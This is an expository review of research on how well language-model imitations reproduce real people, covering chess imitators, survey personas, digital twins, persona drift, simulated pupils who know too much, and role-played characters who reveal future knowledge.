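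Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this "skill selection". They distinguish it from denoising and from "skill generalization", in which a model combines knowledge from different sources to answer a question that no single source could. To test all three, they needed facts that no model could already have learned, so they invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, linked by 54,500 facts (for example, Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss). They created artificial sources, each with its own mix of true and false beliefs about this world, and trained models on the text these sources produced.

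In the denoising test, each source knew a fixed share of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 sources that each knew 20 percent of the facts, GPT-2, a model from 2019, got over 80 percent right at a temperature of zero. This works because about 20 of the 100 sources agree on the truth about any given fact, while the other 80 are wrong in many different ways. At a temperature of 1, the model was about as accurate as a single source.

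For skill selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each source its own strengths. A number called alpha, between 0 and 1, set how far sources kept to what they knew. If a source is right about a share *s* of a topic, it writes down each fact on that topic with this probability:

alpha × *s* + (1 − alpha)

At an alpha of 0, sources write about everything equally. At 1, a source that is right about 90 percent of one topic and 1 percent of another writes down 90 percent of its beliefs about the first and 1 percent of its beliefs about the second. At 0.8, it writes down 92 percent and about 21 percent, so many more false beliefs about the second topic enter the corpus. The model's accuracy rose steadily as alpha went from 0.8 to 1. With enough sources and a high alpha, the model got nearly everything right, even when each source knew only 1 percent of the facts.

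The gardening columnist was stricter with herself than any of these sources. She could have correctly answered 40 percent of the questions outside her speciality but attempted only 5 percent of them in print. If most writers behave like her, each subject will be covered mostly by people who understand it, and a model that learns from all of them will know more than any one of them.

Skill generalization was much harder. The questions had two steps, such as who heads the government of the place where Glimmerhold died. One source had the fact about where Glimmerhold died and another had the fact about who governed the place, but no source had both. Abreu and colleagues trained a somewhat larger model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, on 80,000 examples of two-step facts for which a single source had both parts. It then answered 34 percent of the new questions correctly. Ignoring the first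 step and giving the most common answer of the right kind would have scored 20 percent. Varying the wording of the single facts in the training text raised the model's score to 37 percent.

Accuracy rose to over 60 percent when the model wrote out the intermediate step. Once it has written "Galadron Abyss", some source could have answered the rest of the question, so the task has changed from generalisation to selection. The same could happen with facts from one person's work. Margaret might name a bridge's designer in one column and mention his other bridges in a column ten years later, without ever noticing that the two columns together answer a question a reader once asked her. An imitation that reasons in writing could well combine them.

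### Errors that survive

The invented sources in the denoising test made their errors independently of each other, but people don't. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues took chess positions that had come up more than ten times on Lichess and trained a network to predict whether more than a tenth of the players in each position would blunder. They defined a blunder as a move that cuts the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. The network was right 76.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, which shows that blunders cluster in certain positions.

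Denoising can work even in a difficult position. If 60 percent of players split evenly among six wrong moves and 40 percent find the right one, the right move is still the most common. Denoising fails when more players make one tempting mistake than choose any other move, and a low temperature then makes the model repeat that mistake almost every time. Similarly, if most writers repeat a myth about Napoleon's height, a model that gives the most common answer will repeat it too. Selection can still correct the myth if historians write about Napoleon's height more often than everyone else does, but that seems unlikely.

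People's errors also differ from person to person and are far from random. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) started from Maia, a model that predicts the moves of typical players at a given level, and fine-tuned a separate copy for each of 400 club players. Given 100 games by one player, the copy that best predicted the moves was the right player's 98.3 percent of the time. When they used only the player's blunders, accuracy rose slightly, to 98.9 percent. A later system by Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), described in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, identified a player among 47,864 from 100 games with 94.4 percent accuracy.

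So a player's blunders are at least as recognisable as the rest of their play. A model that has learned them well will repeat them, and lowering the temperature should make it repeat the most habitual ones more reliably than the player does. But learning them takes a lot of data. For players with 40,000 games, McIlroy-Young and colleagues used fine-tuning to raise the share of correctly predicted moves from 52.8 to 58.0 percent. With 5,000 games the gain was under two points, and with 1,000 games fine-tuning made the predictions worse. Few writers leave behind as many decisions as 40,000 games contain. A model trained on less data will tend to replace a person's own errors with typical ones, and denoising can then remove many of those.

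### Originals who are better than the pool

The same reliance on typical behaviour can make an imitation worse than an exceptional original. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on 91 million Lichess games by players of all levels, along with the players' ratings. Allie then played thousands of online games against people, with the aim of matching each opponent's strength. It performed at 1134 against opponents rated about 1100, but at only 2136 against opponents rated about 2500, who are in the top half a percent on the site. A version that was set to play like a 2500 player and always chose its most probable move reached 2260. Denoising probably helped, but the model was still much weaker than the players it was supposed to imitate.

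Allie caught up only when the researchers added a search through possible continuations, which ran longer in positions where a person would have thought longer. Its performance then rose to 2528. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, had likewise found that adding search to imitation produced stronger play in chess and Go. Game records contain the moves that strong players chose but not the calculation behind them, and a network that picks a move without looking ahead can't always find the same one.

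*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) found the same gap in Maia-3, the most accurate predictor of human moves. Maia-3 predicted 60.1 percent of moves in fast games by players rated above 3000. Adding Stockfish's analysis of the likely moves raised this to 66.1 percent. Information about each player's style added only another 0.2 points.

If a great mathematician published her proofs but not her months of failed attempts, a model imitating her might learn her conclusions and how she presented them, but not how she reached them. This limit applies only to what the model learns from her published work. A model that has become good at mathematics by other means could prove theorems she couldn't, while still writing in her style.

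### How much the individual adds

A study of chess champions illustrates how much of an imitation can come from the general model. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) built imitations of 16 famous twentieth-century players, including Capablanca, Fischer and Kasparov. They used Maia-2, a model trained on games played online, and started from its setting for players rated above 2000. They froze the model and trained only a small set of numbers to represent each champion.

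Before this training, Maia-2 predicted 45.0 percent of the champions' moves in games held back for testing. Afterwards it predicted 45.5 percent. The biggest gain was for Alekhine, from 45.8 to 47.2 percent, while the predictions for Capablanca, Korchnoi and Larsen got slightly worse. So nearly all of the imitation's ability to predict Kasparov's moves came from other players.

The gain was so small partly because the model was frozen. McIlroy-Young and colleagues got much larger gains by retraining the whole network on club players with many more games. But their early attempts with grandmasters did not produce the same gains. They suggest that the strongest players mostly choose moves close to the best available, which would leave less room for personal style to affect the predictions.

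Sogliuzzo and colleagues also compared the overall pattern of each champion's moves with the imitation's, on a scale where 0 means identical. Training on the champion reduced the average difference from 0.159 to 0.141. Two sets of games by the same champion differed by 0.046, so training closed only about a sixth of the gap to that level. Adding search reduced the difference to 0.101, but the imitation then predicted only 26.3 percent of moves. The researchers warn that some of this apparent improvement may come from search smoothing out the pattern.

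They did not measure how well any of the imitations played. Allie's results suggest that an imitation of Kasparov that doesn't use search would lose badly to the real one, though it might still avoid a few of the blunders he made when tired.

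## Are imitations more consistent than the people they imitate?

It is hard to predict someone's survey answers from their age, country and values, but much easier to predict the answers of an imitation built from the same facts. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) measured the difference with 14,000 imitations, each built from one real respondent to the European Social Survey. The prompt listed 31 facts about the respondent: country, nine details such as age, schooling and health, and 21 statements about values, such as how much following rules mattered to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions that the respondent had also answered, on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion. The models received each question separately, so an imitation couldn't look back at its earlier answers to make later ones consistent.

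### How much the profile decides

Suchecki and Florès fitted a formula that predicts answers from the 31 facts, once for the people and once for each model. They wanted to know how much variance (a measure of how widely answers spread) the profile produced, and they put everyone on the same scale by calculating:

share of the answers' variance that the profile explains × (variance of these answers ÷ variance of people's answers)

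The result was 0.192 for people, so the profile accounts for about a fifth of the differences between their answers. It was 0.617 for Gemini's imitations and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini's. The profile determines the imitations' answers far more strongly than it does those of real people, which Suchecki and Florès call over-determination.

The effect was strongest when a line in the profile resembled the question. One question was whether obedience is the most important thing for children to learn. The line about following rules produced more than three times as much variation in GPT-5-mini's answers as all 31 facts together produced in people's answers. Many real people follow rules themselves but don't much care whether children are obedient.

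When Suchecki and Florès withheld the three most influential facts for each question, the profile explained about half as much of the variation in GPT-5-mini's answers. The answers also became more alike, with the most common answer's share rising from 45 to 55 percent. With less information, the model usually fell back on a typical answer. An imitation of a columnist might well do the same on subjects that her columns never mention.

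Interest in politics was an exception, because the profile explained less variation among the imitations than among people. The imitations hardly varied, since 80 percent of Gemini's and 89 percent of GPT-5-mini's were "quite interested", compared with 33 percent of people.

### More typical than the person

The conditional mean is the average answer of all the people who share a profile. Suchecki and Florès estimated it for each respondent from other people's answers. The imitations' answers correlated with the conditional mean at 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini), compared with 0.44 for the real people's answers.

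People resemble others with the same profile less than a language model does because a person's answer also reflects everything the profile leaves out, such as her upbringing, a recent argument or a misreading of the question. When a prediction explains 0.192 of the variance in people's answers, its correlation with those answers is about the square root of 0.192, or 0.44. The correlation could reach 1 only if everyone with the same profile gave the same answer.

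Suppose women with a certain profile rate their trust in other people at 5 out of 10 on average, but one of them gives a rating of 2 and another gives 8. A model's imitations of both women give a rating of 5. Each imitation is more typical of the group than the woman it imitates, but its rating is 3 points away from hers.

The correlation between an imitation and the particular person it stood for was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. If the imitations resembled people only through their type, the correlations would be roughly 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Gemini and 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24 for GPT-5-mini. So nearly all of the likeness came from the type, as one would expect when the model has only a profile. The formula fitted to people's answers used the same facts and did better, with a correlation of 0.44.

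The imitations were more "typical" than real people only after correcting for the models' overall biases. On average, the models' answers to a question were about half a standard deviation away from people's, usually towards more political engagement and more concern about the climate (post-training may be one cause). Before Suchecki and Florès subtracted these shifts, the imitations were about as far from the conditional mean as real people were. After the subtraction, GPT-5-mini's average squared distance was 46 percent smaller than people's, and Gemini's was 27 percent smaller. The imitations capture how a Polish pensioner tends to differ from a Swedish student, but the model's overall shifts affect both.

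People also answer surveys carelessly, which makes them look less predictable than they are. Suchecki and Florès calculated that carelessness and other noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to explain the gap with GPT-5-mini. That is hard to believe because Park and colleagues found that people repeated about four-fifths of their survey answers two weeks later.

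### Opinions that come as a package

If the same few facts drive the answers to many questions, those answers will move together. To measure this, Suchecki and Florès broke the variation in the 15 answers down into independent patterns and calculated:

1 ÷ (the sum of the squares of each pattern's share of the variation)

The score would be 1 if one pattern explained everything and 15 if 15 patterns mattered equally. People scored 9.67, Gemini's imitations 5.03 and GPT-5-mini's 5.31. So knowing some of an imitation's opinions lets you guess the rest much better than you could with a person.

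Political scientists call this "constraint". Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most people's political opinions are only loosely connected, and that the people with tightly connected opinions are mainly those who follow politics closely. Constraint is different from logical consistency. Someone who wants strict climate laws and lower spending on veterans may have an unusual combination of views that is hard to predict, but she isn't contradicting herself.

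*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes. Across the models, the imitations' opinions were substantially more constrained, or tied to one another, than people's. Controlling for the demographic facts in the profiles reduced this constraint far more for imitations than for people, which suggests that these facts tied the imitations' opinions together. The imitations also overemphasised the main dimension of disagreement and lacked some of the lesser ones.

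The size of the effect varies a lot. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) built imitations of American survey respondents from their age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The imitations' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the three models, showed the largest effect. But unlike the other two, it answered all the questions at once and could have made its answers fit together, so the result doesn't show that better models exaggerate consistency more.

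More information about the person helps. The imitations that Park and colleagues built from interviews and survey answers were much less constrained than the ones they built from demographic information.

| | People | Imitations from demographic facts | Imitations from interview and survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between two opinions | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Share of variation along the main dimension | 14% | 43% | 24% |
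| Average correlation between an opinion and ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The excess on each measure was about 60 percent smaller in the richer imitations. Noise in people's answers explains little of the rest. People's first and second answers had a correlation of 0.76 on questions with graded answers. Dividing people's 0.12 by that correlation gives a rough corrected figure of 0.16, still below 0.21.

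However, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* and found that more detailed profiles improved some models' predictions and worsened others'. They also report that models often answer too consistently.

### The Columbia mega-study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), based mainly at Columbia University, tested digital twins on a much wider range of tasks. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reports 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The team preregistered the studies, recording their plans before collecting the data. The 1,784 participants had already answered over 500 questions, including personality tests, reasoning tests and economic choices. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers and had it complete the same new studies as that person.

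Peng and colleagues scored each twin's accuracy by dividing the gap between its answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' for each outcome.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
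|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with all of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins built from the full data were barely more accurate than twins built from demographic facts, and the difference could easily be chance. The correlation did improve, because twins can rank people correctly even when their individual answers are wrong. Suppose two people of the same age and background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographic facts might give 3 for both, and twins built from the full data might give 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the full-data twins rank the two people correctly.

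A better model might not have helped much. Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0. A conventional statistical model with the same personal data stayed below 0.29, even after training on up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. Much of what people did in these studies apparently can't be predicted from 500 earlier answers.

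Peng and colleagues describe five ways the twins distorted the people they imitated. They call the first *insufficient individuation*. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and a twin's answers were closer to those the model gave with no personal information (an average gap of 0.175 on a scale of 0 to 1) than to those of its own person (0.252). They also found *stereotyping*. The twins' answers were closer still to those of imitations built only from demographic facts such as age, party and income (0.132), even though each person had spent over two hours answering questions.

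The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance (*representation bias*). They also had *ideological biases*, expressing more trust in other people, more support for government regulation of fees and more comfort with algorithms that screen job applicants than their originals did.

The fifth distortion, *hyper-rationality*, covers both knowledge and choices. Twins tended to answer factual questions correctly, and they avoided some well-known human weaknesses. People often become keener on a product when a seller adds a slightly worse version of it, and they tend to pick the middle option of three, but the twins did neither. In an experiment that Peng and colleagues had newly designed, the twins also showed no default effect, which is the tendency to stick with a preselected option. They showed the effect strongly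 in a famous experiment, and Peng and colleagues suspect that its result was in the model's training data. If so, an imitation may show a human weakness mainly in experiments that the training data covers.

Park and colleagues later tested their own imitations for several of these distortions. Imitations built from a person's interview and survey answers agreed with that person 73 percent of the time and with a simulation given no information about the person 64 percent of the time, the reverse of the Columbia result. Park and colleagues used a newer model and asked mostly about attitudes, which are probably easier to infer from an interview than reactions to an unfamiliar experiment. But adding the interview and survey answers did not make the imitations' choices in economic games any less rational.

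### How the same twins can score 88 percent and 0.2

The 85 percent accuracy reported in the original 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study can be reconciled with a correlation of 0.197 because the 85 percent is a ratio. Park and colleagues divided how often an imitation matched the person by how often the person gave the same answer two weeks later. In the current version, the ratio for imitations built from interviews alone is 69.4 ÷ 79.5, or 87 percent. Giving everybody the most common answer would score 59.3 ÷ 79.5, or 75 percent, without any information about any individual. An earlier test of the Columbia twins used the same kind of ratio and reported 88 percent.

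Both groups also calculated correlations between the imitations' answers and people's. Park and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person across many questions, while Peng and colleagues calculated one for each question across many participants and their twins.

Suppose Anna answers three questions with 7, 4 and 2, and Ben answers them with 6, 5 and 1. A model imitating them answers 7, 4 and 1 for both. Across the questions, its answers have a correlation of 0.99 with Anna's and 0.94 with Ben's, because most people give a high answer to the first question and a low answer to the third. But its answers contain no information about how Anna and Ben differ, because they are the same for both. Peng and colleagues score such cases as 0.

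A high correlation across questions shows that an imitation gives a believable set of answers. The correlation across people, which is low for twins, shows whether it imitates Anna in particular. Someone who talks to only one imitation sees its believable answers but can't check the correlation across people.

### One person in several situations

Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that a fixed profile, however detailed, leaves out how people's behaviour changes between work, home and friends. A resident who distrusts the authorities may ignore a flood warning from the city but leave at once when a neighbour knocks. Describing this resident to the model as someone who "distrusts authorities" doesn't specify which messenger they would listen to.

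Harry and Feng divide a person's reaction to a situation into the reaction typical of people like her and a remainder that is hers alone. They prove that an imitation with a fixed profile can't track this remainder if two assumptions hold:

- The person who builds the profile knows nothing about the remainder beyond what the original's demographics and general type reveal.
- The situations in which the original turns up reveal nothing more about it either.

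Harry and Feng also prove that if the assumptions are only slightly wrong, the imitation can track the remainder only slightly. The assumptions already contain much of this conclusion, since a model can't reproduce something that none of its information bears on. The result's relevance to a given imitation therefore depends on whether the assumptions are true of it. The first assumption is plausible for an imitation built from a short profile, but false for one built from ten years of messages to friends, colleagues and family, which show how the person behaves in different company. Harry and Feng accept that their result may not apply to such material. An imitation built from Margaret's newspaper columns comes closer to meeting the assumption, because she wrote all of them in the same role.

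To test the idea, Harry and Feng used three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, written in different forums and scored for the personality they expressed. About 1 percent of the variation in the scores came from stable differences between people. When Claude Haiku 4.5 played the same users from fixed profiles, the share was 91 percent. Mentioning the forum in the prompt lowered it to 80 percent. Having the model act out a different identity depending on the forum lowered it to 28.5 percent, but these imitations were no better at tracking how each person changed between forums.

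The 1 percent figure probably understates how stable people are. An earlier analysis of the same posts, which did not remove measurement noise, attributed 72 to 74 percent of the variation to changes within people. Three Reddit posts are also not much to judge someone's personality by, but the imitations would look too stable by either figure.

### Repeated questions, new wording and long conversations

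When asked the same question twice, imitations are sometimes less steady than people and sometimes steadier. Bang and colleagues measured how often answers moved from one side of the scale to the other. People's answers did this in 8.1 percent of cases over ten days. Imitations built by existing methods on the model Qwen3.8-27B did it in 14.9 to 18.1 percent. With Bang and colleagues' own method, the figure was 7.4 percent. Their method gives most imitations some fixed departures from their party's line and sharpens the answers much as a low temperature would. With another model, Gemma 4, all but one of the methods produced imitations that switched less often than people. (Bang and colleagues had adjusted all the answers to match public totals, which adds some randomness.) An imitation's steadiness therefore depends a lot on the model and the method, and also on the temperature, since a low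 temperature makes a model repeat its most probable answer.

An imitation's answers can vary between attempts, but this variation doesn't reproduce the individual differences that the profile missed. Suchecki and Florès gave GPT-5-mini 1,000 of their profiles three times each. Two answers to the same question matched 70.5 percent of the time, but the variation between attempts was only 12 percent as large as the variation in people's answers that the profile couldn't explain.

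Imitations also react more strongly than people to what they have just read. Bang and colleagues simulated an experiment in which people read a news item on a subject such as crime or health care and then gave their views on government spending. The real participants' views on the subject moved by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The views of imitations built from demographic facts moved by 0.64 with Qwen and 0.45 with Gemma. Park and colleagues' imitations overstated the effects of five published experiments by a median factor of 8.2 when built from demographic facts, and by 4.9 when built from interviews and surveys.

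Small changes to the prompt can also change the results. Harry and Feng simulated a study of advertisements for a medical trial, in which trust in the healthcare system changed how people reacted to one of the advertisements. Fixed profiles reproduced the direction of five of the six published effects. When Harry and Feng added one neutral sentence about the advertisement's theme, the profiles reproduced none of the six. Guessing would get three right on average, so the original five were weak evidence that the imitations had captured anything about trust.

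Imitations can also lose their character as a conversation goes on, which researchers call persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which copies of Llama 2 drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to each other. Baltaji and colleagues (2024) found that instructions to debate made the characters less stable. These models are old, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites 2026 work in which several kinds of model still followed their instructions less well as conversations grew longer. One proposed explanation is that the description of the character makes up less and less of the text the model is working from.

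How much a model drifts out of character seems to depend on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked three models' internal activity and found drift most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, while conversations about coding stayed stable. The study tracked the models' default assistant character, so it is only indirect evidence about imitations of people. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* reports that models that stop following their instructions return to their usual way of responding. An imitation that drifts may well end up closer to the default character, so a simulated Margaret who starts out cantankerous could become quite reasonable over a long conversation.

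One explanation fits all this, though nobody has tested it as a whole. The model gives more weight to the text in its prompt than a person would give to the same facts. While the profile makes up most of the prompt, the imitation's opinions fit its type and each other more closely than a real person's do. Adding a news item or a sentence can then shift those opinions more than it would shift a person's, and a long conversation can outweigh the profile. So imitations are more consistent than people from one opinion to the next, and probably from one situation to another, but less consistent when the wording changes or the conversation runs long. Margaret contradicts herself about the footbridge because she has mixed feelings about it, while her imitation would more likely do so because the tester has just mentioned the cost of repairs.

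## Do imitations know more than the people they imitate?

An imitation of Margaret could probably explain how to treat black spot on roses, although she has never grown roses and her columns never mention them. Her 300 columns of 800 words each total 240,000 words. Even if the model was pretrained on only a trillion words, which is few for a current model, her work would amount to about one word in four million. Fine-tuning on so little text changes how the model sounds and which subjects it brings up, but doesn't remove what it learned about roses. The columns also don't train it to withhold this knowledge, because Margaret never wrote about how little she knows about gardening.

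People who build simulated pupils for trainee teachers to practise on have the same problem. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call it the competence paradox in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*: developers train a model to be good at nearly everything, then ask it to play a learner who understands only part of a subject. Yuan and colleagues argue that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert habits shape its reasoning even when it plays a novice. Its mistakes may then look like an expert's answer with an error added, whereas a child who misunderstands subtraction makes the same kind of mistake on problem after problem. The paper reports no measurements, but other researchers have tested much of what it describes.

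### Everyone knows the melting point of aluminium

The term "hyper-accuracy" comes from a simulated guessing contest in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022). Models played 1,500 people, each identified only by a title and surname, such as Ms. Olson, and estimated ten quantities that few people know, such as the melting point of aluminium. Five of the questions came from an earlier study with real participants, and five were new.

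Most of the people simulated by the most recent models of the time, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave exactly the right answer, such as 660 degrees Celsius for the melting point of aluminium. On the five older questions, at least the middle half of their estimates had no error. Earlier GPT models were not this accurate, and Aher and colleagues suspected that post-training for truthfulness caused the change.

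They also asked GPT-4 for a story in which a five-year-old called Alice thinks about travelling to the moon. Alice has overheard her father say that it is 238,900 miles away. Counting on her fingers and toes, she works out that a car going 60 miles an hour would take 3,982 hours, or 166 days, which is correct.

The models couldn't predict which questions Ms. Olson in particular would get wrong, because a surname gives almost no information about what she knows. But they had plenty of evidence that most people can't recite melting points and that five-year-olds can't do long division. More information about the person doesn't necessarily help, since the Columbia twins gave near-perfect factual answers.

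### A reading test for simulated ten-year-olds

The clearest measurement comes from *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026). It used 71,789 answers that 2,359 children in Norway, aged 8 to 11, had given to multiple-choice, true-or-false and tick-box questions about short texts. Balog and Bakken split the school classes into two halves. For each of the 1,198 children in one half, they had a model answer the same questions. They asked the model for the answers of a typical 10- or 11-year-old in Norway and told it that the pupil might not always be right.

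The children answered 68.7 percent of the questions correctly. The six models scored between 95.6 percent (Mixtral-8x22B) and 98.5 percent (Gemini-3.7-Flash). Balog and Bakken also prompted two of the models in Norwegian, which made almost no difference.

They also compared how the scores were spread, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P be the share of children at each score, Q the share of imitations at that score, and M the average of P and Q. The divergence is:

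½ × (sum of P × log₂(P ÷ M)) + ½ × (sum of Q × log₂(Q ÷ M))

It is 0 if the two groups have identical distributions and 1 if they have no scores in common. If half the children scored high and half scored low, while every imitation scored high, it would be 0.31.

When the real children were split into two halves, the halves differed by only 0.006, while the models differed from the children by 0.634 to 0.773. Random guessing came closer to the children, at 0.518, even though its average of 37.8 percent correct is slightly further from the children's average than the models' averages are. Guessers' scores vary, while nearly all the simulated pupils scored close to full marks.

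The models had each text in front of them, so the test measures reading skill more than stored knowledge. The prompt also described an age group, not a particular child. A literate adult would probably get nearly everything right too, and an adult pretending to be ten would have to decide which mistakes to make, which is harder than making the right number of them. Balog and Bakken randomly changed correct answers from two models to wrong ones until the average matched the children's. The spread of scores then looked much more realistic, with divergences of about 0.1, but the questions that were hard for the imitations were rarely the ones that were hard for the children. The rank correlation of question difficulty was below 0.1, compared with 0.85 between two halves of the group of real children.

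Asking for a realistic number of mistakes worked with only one of the two models. When the prompt specified a weak reader who gets 65 to 70 percent right, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite scored within about 7 points of the children's average, while Llama-3.3-70B's score barely changed.

Balog and Bakken's own remedy limits what the imitation can remember. The model reads the text, writes down at most four facts, and answers the questions from those facts alone. With Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, this reduced the gap between the averages from 28.5 points to 3.1 and the divergence from 0.713 to 0.086. Agreement on which questions were hard improved much less, with the rank correlation rising from 0.22 to 0.30. Keeping four random facts from a list of twelve worked about as well as keeping the four the model ranked most important, so the improvement came mainly from limiting the number of facts. Balog and Bakken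 don't suggest that children forget in this way.

The remedy works because the researchers could remove the text that contained the answers. Margaret's imitation gets its information about roses from pretraining, so removing text from its prompt would not remove that information.

### Keeping up a misunderstanding

A builder can also tell the model exactly what the character doesn't understand. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied simulated pupils whose written profiles listed what each pupil knew, how the pupil reasoned and which misconceptions to keep. They call it "competence leakage" when a simulated pupil shows knowledge or skill beyond the profile. They analyzed 130 conversations with teachers, containing 3,339 remarks by the pupils.

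Xu and colleagues chose conversations in which human raters had found at least one departure from the pupil's profile, so the sample can show what the departures are like but not how often they occur. In subtraction lessons, the pupil used knowledge or methods it should have lacked in 67 percent of the departures, compared with 55 percent in science and 37 percent in addition. In a further 8 to 12 percent, the pupil noticed its own misconception, or learned from the lesson when the profile required it not to.

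Xu and colleagues then gave several models the teacher's remark that had come just before a leak. GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the original pupils, broke the subtraction profile in 62 percent of cases when it received only the remark. When it also received the preceding conversation, it did so in 70 to 90 percent of cases, depending on how they presented the conversation. In science, the rate rose from 22 percent to between 33 and 47 percent. These rates are high partly because every case had already produced a leak once. The increase suggests that testing with one question at a time will tend to underestimate how much an imitation leaks over a whole lesson.

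More capable models generally leaked less, but in the Norwegian study the most capable models scored furthest above the children. The instructions may explain this difference. Xu and colleagues' profiles spelled out what the pupil misunderstood, and better models are usually better at following explicit instructions. Balog and Bakken gave only an age, so the model had to infer what a ten-year-old would miss. In conversation, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly more when set to reason at length than when set not to reason.

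Correction is a particular weak point. A pupil who adds the tops and bottoms of fractions separately will say that 1/2 + 1/4 = 2/6. If a teacher explains that the fractions need a common denominator, the pupil may see the mistake. Advice about multiplication shouldn't help, and neither should being told only to try again. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, gave simulated pupils these three kinds of feedback and calculated:

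share who switch to the right answer after relevant feedback − average share who switch after the other two kinds

A score of 1 would mean that pupils always correct themselves after relevant feedback and never otherwise. On arithmetic problems, pupils played by GPT-OSS-120B switched to the right answer 96 percent of the time after relevant feedback, 94 percent after irrelevant feedback and 93 percent after being told only that they were wrong. That is a score of about 0.02. Across the seven models, two sets of problems and two kinds of prompt, the highest score was 0.14.

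The models apparently solved the problem again from scratch as soon as anyone objected. In one case, a simulated pupil received irrelevant advice but still corrected itself by pointing out that absolute values can't be negative, a fact mentioned only in the relevant advice.

Do and colleagues did not test real children, who might also find the error when a teacher says their answer is wrong. The models also received only the pupil's wrong answer and had to infer the misconception behind it. But in a follow-up where the models first explained how they had reached the wrong answer, several of the stronger ones gave explanations that fitted the misconception well and still dropped it at the first correction. Further training on examples of stubborn pupils raised one small model's score by 0.555.

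If Margaret credited the viaduct to the wrong man, she might defend the claim for fifteen minutes. A language model imitating her would be less likely to make the mistake, and if it did, it would probably drop the claim as soon as a reader objected.

### Characters who know the future

It is often unclear what a living person knows, but a character from the past can't know about later events. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) placed 14 characters from four series of novels at particular points in their stories and told the model playing them not to mention anything that happened later. For example, a first-year Harry Potter might be asked who his wife is. GPT-4o handled only 46 percent of questions about the future correctly. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 46.5 to 33.5 percent when it could search the full text of the books, because the search gave it more information about later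 events to reveal.

The models could usually tell which events lay in the character's future, but GPT-4o didn't use this ability when it was simply told to be Harry. Ahn and colleagues had it work out when the event in the question took place before answering as the character, and they added a warning to the prompt if the event came later in the story. GPT-4o then got 94.5 percent of the questions about the future right.

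Newer models have the same problem. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions on modern inventions, and on people and things from outside the characters' worlds. They asked whether the character had heard of each one, and the right answer was always no. In a separate conversation, they asked a factual question about the same thing, with four possible answers and the option to decline.

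| Model | Correctly denies having heard of it | Correctly declines the factual question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% |

About half the time, a character played by GPT-5.5 denied having heard of something in one conversation and answered a question about it in the other. Some of the right answers could have been lucky guesses, so Han and colleagues asked the same questions again with the model playing the person or character each question was about. GPT-5.5 passed this check in 510 of the 519 cases where it had recognised the limit of the original character's knowledge and still given the right answer. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, passed in 51 of 101, so more of its apparent knowledge may have been luck. The multiple-choice format also encourages answering, and characters might decline more often in ordinary conversation.

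Developers can avoid most of this by training the model only on text written up to a certain date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes models trained this way that showed no later knowledge in tests on American presidents and major events. Keeping out all later information is hard, though. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that some got through the filters, partly in the metadata of old documents.

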